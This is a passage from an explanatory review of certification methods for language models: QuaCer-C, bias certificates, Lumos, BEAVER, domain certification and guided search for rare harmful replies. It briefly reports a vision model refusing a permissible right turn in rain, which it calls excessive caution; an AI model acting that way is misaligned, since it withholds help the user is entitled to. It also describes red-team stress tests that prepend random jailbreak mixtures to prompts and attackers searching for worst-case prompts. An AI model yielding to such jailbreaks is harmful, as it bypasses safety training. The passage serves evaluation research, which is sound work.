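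The main April table gives Phi-3 3B Vanilla bounds of 0.50–0.61 without step-by-step prompting. The revised prompts thus raised its score by more than the 0.11 that the reasoning instructions had added. It is unknown whether those instructions would add as much to the new score. They may have worked mainly by helping the model avoid wrong turns that the new Vanilla prompts no longer contain.

The prompts can also differ between models in the same experiment. The program trims the supporting text to fit each model's input limit, keeping the sentences needed for the question and filling any remaining space with less relevant ones. A model with a larger limit may therefore receive more irrelevant text. This may rarely matter, since most Wikipedia summaries are short, but when it does, the models' certificates cover slightly different distributions of prompts.

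### Does the test measure comprehension?

A model can choose the right option without understanding the passage, either by remembering the fact from training or by guessing.

In April 2025, Chaudhary and colleagues defined knowledge comprehension as retrieving and reasoning over information "from context or parametric knowledge", which is what a model stores in its weights during training. Under that definition, a model can legitimately answer from memory. The title of the AISTATS paper instead uses the term reading comprehension, which Chaudhary and colleagues describe in the abstract as extracting and reasoning over information in the prompt. If the score is meant to measure that skill, answers from memory make it too high.

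The choice of starting entities makes this more likely. Chaudhary and colleagues took them from the 2,000 entities with the most outgoing arrows or from especially dense parts of the graph. One is the film *Batman Begins*, and a model trained on Wikipedia may be able to name its director and his birthplace regardless of what the prompt contains.

Asking the same questions without the passages would directly test whether a model answers from memory. If it scored nearly as well, the certificate would mostly reflect its memory. The additional experiments in the April appendix don't include this test. The distractor results provide some indirect evidence, since Gemini-1.5-Flash could not have lost 28 points on Wikidata5m if it had ignored the prompt and answered from memory. The high PrimeKG scores are harder to interpret, because either good reading or good recall of medical facts would produce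 them.

Guessing is easier to quantify. The worked examples in the prompt have five options each, and if the real questions do too, a random guess is right 20% of the time. Suppose a model works out the answer to a share $c$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score is

$$s = c + \frac{1-c}{5}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{s-0.2}{0.8}.$$

For GPT-4o with distractors on Wikidata5m, a score of 0.68 gives $c = 0.60$, while Llama-3.2 3B's score of 0.33 gives only about 0.16. The compressed Llama-3.2 1B has average bounds of 0.20 to 0.31, so it may have done little better than chance. The scores aren't comparable with those from February 2024, when models had to write their own answers and so couldn't guess from a list.

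A model can often do better than a random guess by ruling out options of the wrong kind. If the question asks for the birthplace of the director of *Batman Begins*, the options may include the film and its director, neither of which is a place. If three places remain, a guess has a one-in-three chance of being right. Distractors often don't prevent this, because they branch off before the last step. Here, a distractor would be another director, whom the model could also rule out.

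## How QuaCer-C compares with other guarantees for language models, 2024 to 2026

The Clopper-Pearson formula needs only a count of successes, so the same procedure works for any property that a program can check in a model's replies. The Illinois group soon applied it to social bias, then built a general language for writing specifications. By 2026, researchers there and elsewhere had also developed guarantees that cover either a single prompt or every possible prompt.

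### Counterfactual bias

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, draw sets of prompts instead of single prompts. The prompts in a set differ only in the demographic group they mention. For example, one prompt asks the model to complete a sentence about a man in some profession, and the other does the same for a woman. A program puts the same random prefix in front of both prompts and sends them to the model separately. A bias detector then compares the replies, and the set counts as a failure if the detector finds a disparity. Each set is one trial, and the certificate bounds the probability that a random set gets unbiased replies.

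Some prefixes are random strings of tokens. Others are random mixtures of jailbreaks, which are texts written to get around a model's safety training. For open models, a third kind is made by adding small random changes to a jailbreak's numerical representation.

The random mixtures revealed a weakness in GPT-4 that a fixed test had missed. When one standard jailbreak was placed before prompts from the BOLD dataset, 99.9% of GPT-4's results were unbiased. With random mixtures, its average bounds were 0.80 to 0.96. Mistral 7B's results were 100% unbiased without any prefix, but its bounds with the mixtures were 0.22 to 0.42.

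Each certificate uses only 50 sets, so even a model with no failures gets a lower bound of $0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.93$. With random strings as prefixes, all nine models had an average lower bound of 0.92 or 0.93 and an average upper bound of 1.0 on BOLD. They showed almost no bias in this test, but it was too small to rank them.

The detector agreed with human judges in only 76% of cases. It flagged almost nothing when the models got no prefix, so false alarms on ordinary replies seem rare. The drops for GPT-4 and Mistral are therefore probably real. Any bias the detector misses makes the bounds too high. Refusals also count as unbiased, so a model that refuses every request would get a perfect certificate.

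### Specifications as short programs

Until late 2025, each kind of certificate had its own sampling code. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a small programming language for writing specifications. A Lumos program sets the number of trials, the error rate and the type of interval. It then draws items from a graph, builds a prompt from them and scores the model's reply as a success or failure.

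Lumos runs these steps from the same starting state in every trial, using fresh random numbers, so the trials are independent. This works only if outside tools, such as graders, keep no memory of earlier trials and don't change during the test.

One Lumos program recreates the PrimeKG question about a drug that treats one disease but is contraindicated for another. It draws the drug first, then the disease it treats, then the other disease. Drawing step by step can make some combinations more likely than others, as with the paths in the first version of QuaCer-C. A Lumos user can control this by setting the weights, which anyone can see by reading the program.

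Chaudhary and colleagues also used Lumos to test models that answer questions about images, with road scenes from a driving simulator. When Qwen2-VL 7B was asked whether a right turn was possible, the bounds on its probability of answering correctly were 0.78 to 0.88 in clear weather and 0.03 to 0.10 in heavy rain. The correct answer was always "yes", and in the failure they show, the model advised against turning because of poor visibility. They call the result a critical safety failure, but their example shows excessive caution, which is a fault in a driving assistant though not an obvious danger.

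Another model, Llava, had a more worrying result, with bounds of only 0.19 to 0.30 in clear weather when asked whether the car needed to stop. In one case it described the road as clear when there was a barrier ahead.

### Every likely reply to one prompt

QuaCer-C collects one reply per prompt. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a bad reply one time in ten will pass a single try nine times out of ten. The certificate's bounds on the overall success rate are still valid, but they don't show how many prompts sometimes produce bad replies.

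*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), also from Illinois, bounds the risk of an unacceptable reply to each prompt without sampling replies. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a checker classifies each completed reply as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 0.60 and the unacceptable ones 0.25. The remaining 0.15 is undecided, so the probability of an acceptable reply is between 0.60 and 0.75. These bounds are certain if the checker's classifications are taken as correct.

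Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an unacceptable reply is above 10%. In a test for toxic language, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. But the sampling method's results also had to be certain, so it could only add up the exact probabilities of the replies it drew.

Ordinary statistics would often be enough to show that the probability of a toxic reply exceeds the 10% threshold. For Gemma-3 12B, that probability was at least 68% on average. If seven out of ten sampled replies to a prompt were toxic, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound would be 35%, well above the threshold. Drawing ten replies of up to 32 tokens takes at most 320 calls to the model, while BEAVER averaged 595. BEAVER's advantage is that its bounds are certain, but it takes more calls in easy cases like this one.

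Wadhwa and colleagues cover a distribution of prompts by drawing 300 at random, running BEAVER on each and computing a Clopper-Pearson interval from the number classified as risky. In a test for leaks of private email addresses, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts were risky for each of the five models, at 95% confidence. The paper's introduction applies this figure to all three tasks, but in the detailed results the lower bound for Qwen3-4B on toxicity was only 14%.

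Undecided prompts count as not risky, so only the lower end of the interval is a valid bound on the true share of risky prompts. For Qwen3-30B, 93 of the 300 toxicity prompts were risky, 74 were safe and 133 were undecided, so the true share in that sample could be anywhere from 31% to 75%.

The Lumos paper combines BEAVER with random prompts in another privacy test, and its results show that a certificate can depend heavily on how a model generates its replies. With one reply per prompt under the default settings, Qwen3-4B had bounds of 0.94 to 0.99 on the probability of not revealing private data. When BEAVER accounted for the model's full range of replies, the average bounds over ten specifications were 0.52 to 0.76. A QuaCer-C certificate likewise applies only to the settings used in the test.

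### Every prompt, but only listed replies

None of these methods protects against an attacker who searches for the worst possible prompt. Domain certification does, for a narrower property. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, want to keep a chatbot on its intended subject. They add a small second model, the guide, trained only on text about that subject. The main model $L$ proposes a reply $y$ to the prompt $x$, and the system accepts it only if

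$$L(y\mid x) \le 2^{kN}\,G(y),$$

where $G(y)$ is the probability that the guide gives the reply, $N$ is the reply's length in tokens and $k$ sets how strict the filter is. After a rejection, the main model tries again, up to $T$ times in total.

The guarantee follows directly. If a reply fails the test, the system never outputs it for that prompt. If it passes, each attempt produces it with probability at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. Over $T$ attempts, the probability is therefore at most

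$$T\,2^{kN}\,G(y).$$

The prompt $x$ does not appear in this bound because the guide does not take it as input, so an attacker cannot raise the bound by changing the prompt. Suppose $k=5$, which allows a factor of 32 per token, and the guide gives each token of an off-topic reply a probability of 1/320. The bound then shrinks tenfold with every token, to $10^{-10}$ for a ten-token reply with one attempt.

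Each bound covers only one exact reply. Nobody can list every off-topic reply, so Emde and colleagues certify the worst case in a finite test set. A bound of $10^{-5}$ on each reply gives little protection if an attacker would accept any of 100,000 wordings, since the bounds then add up to 1.

The filter also rejects some good answers. On a medical benchmark, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with a bound of $10^{-5}$, and to 47.7% with a bound of $10^{-10}$. The filter does not check whether an answer is correct. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. By the guide's measure, the reply resembles tax advice, so the system may accept it.

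### Rare failures

For QuaCer-C, very high success rates take a lot of testing. If a model makes no errors on $n$ prompts, its lower bound is $0.025^{1/n}$. To certify 99.9% success at the two-sided 95% level, a tester therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.025}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}700$$

prompts without a single error. One error raises the requirement to about 5,600. Certifying 99.99% takes about ten times as many prompts.

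At the speed of the April 2025 experiments, running 3,700 prompts for one specification would take roughly two and a half to five hours. Even a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would have about a 31% chance of making at least one error on those prompts. The grader would also have to be extremely accurate, because wrongly failing one correct answer in a thousand would by itself equal the permitted failure rate.

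Nazeri and colleagues instead try to prove that a rare harmful reply is possible. Like BEAVER, their method searches the tree of replies to one prompt, but it looks for harmful replies, while BEAVER follows the most probable ones. It first records the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) for 64 harmful and 64 harmless example replies. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction associated with harm. The search then favours partial replies that are probable and whose activations are close to this direction.

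If the direction guides the search poorly, the search finds fewer harmful replies, but the result is still valid. The method adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful replies it finds, so the total can't exceed the true probability of harm.

In one test, Nazeri and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a request for dangerous information and generated 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, so the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0 to 0.052. The guided search raised the lower bound to $4.25 \times 10^{-7}$, or at least about once in 2.4 million replies. The checker was only a short list of forbidden terms, so this bound covers how often those terms appear and doesn't measure how useful a reply would be to someone planning harm.

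This method can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but not that it is safe. In the test above, the best upper bound was still 5.2%, which came from sampling. BEAVER bounds the risk from both sides but is less suited to such rare events. In its published experiments, it stopped once every unfinished reply had a probability below 0.01 or 0.001, so it could stop before finding a harmful reply that occurs once in 2.4 million tries.

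The methods also differ in the access they need and what they cost:

| Method | What it bounds | Inputs covered | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaCer-C | Probability of a correct answer, at 95% confidence | Random prompts from one specification | Prompts and replies | 10–20 minutes per certificate |
| Bias certificates | Probability of no detected bias, at 95% confidence | Random sets of matching prompts | Prompts and replies, plus embeddings for one type of prefix | 1–2 minutes per certificate |
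| Domain certification | Highest probability of each listed off-topic reply | Every prompt | Reply probabilities and a trained guide model | Rejected good answers and repeated attempts |
| BEAVER | Probability of an acceptable reply, with certainty | One prompt, or a random sample of prompts | Next-token probabilities | About 2 minutes per prompt |
| Guided search by Nazeri and colleagues | Lowest possible probability of harm, with certainty | One prompt | Activations and next-token probabilities | About an hour per experiment |

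Only QuaCer-C and most of the bias certificates work for outsiders who can do no more than send prompts to a closed model.

### Is it just a benchmark with error bars?

QuaCer-C uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which anyone can put around a benchmark score, though some statisticians would choose a different interval. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared several methods on simulated test results. The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using a normal curve. With 100 questions, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, these intervals shrink to zero width, as if there were no uncertainty.

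Bowyer and colleagues also consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a more accurate approximation, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about which accuracies are likely.

The choice of method hardly matters with 250 prompts. For 130 correct answers, all four methods give about 0.46 to 0.58. For 250 correct answers, all but the normal-curve method give a lower bound of about 0.985. Clopper-Pearson is still a reasonable choice for a certificate, because its coverage never drops below 95%. Bowyer and colleagues averaged their results over many possible accuracies, and a method can do well on average while falling short at some of them.

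QuaCer-C's main contribution is to define the set of prompts that its confidence interval describes. Ordinary benchmarks often use questions that someone collected rather than a random sample from a defined population, so an interval around the score has no clear meaning beyond those questions. QuaCer-C draws its prompts at random from a distribution defined by a program. Its interval is therefore for the model's accuracy across all the prompts the program could produce, weighted by how likely each one is.

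QuaCer-C also draws new prompts for each test, so a developer can't train a model on the exact questions in advance, as can happen with a published benchmark. The model may still know the underlying facts. A benchmark could have both features if its makers published a random question generator instead of a fixed list, but it would then be much the same as QuaCer-C.

Bowyer and colleagues also warn against treating related questions as independent. If several questions concern the same passage, a model may get all of them wrong because the passage is hard. This problem doesn't affect a single QuaCer-C certificate, which covers only questions from one specification, but it matters when someone uses fifty certificates to judge a model's performance on Wikidata5m as a whole.

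Fifty certificates with 250 prompts each produce 12,500 answers. If these answers were independent, the standard error would be about 0.004 for a model that is right half the time. But if accuracy varied between starting entities with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error for entities in general would be about $0.15/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.021$, roughly five times as large, even with a random sample of fifty entities. More questions about the same fifty entities would barely reduce it.

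### Being right every time

A success rate also doesn't show whether a model answers the same question consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related prompts.

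Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so these scores don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. Errors in visual perception, which QuaCer-C doesn't test, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But the difference between average accuracy and consistency also applies to reading questions.

Suppose one model always fails on 3% of the facts in a specification, however the question is worded, while another has an independent 3% chance of failing on each wording of each question. Both have a 97% success rate, so QuaCer-C would tend to give them similar certificates. If a tester asks about each fact in four wordings, the first model answers all four correctly for 97% of the facts, and the second does so for about 89% ($0.97^4$).

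QuaCer-C could measure this with a small change. The program would draw a path through the graph, ask the question with four random sets of aliases, and count a success only if all four answers were right. The bias certificates already treat a set of prompts as one trial. The Clopper-Pearson formula would stay the same, but each certificate would need four times as many replies.
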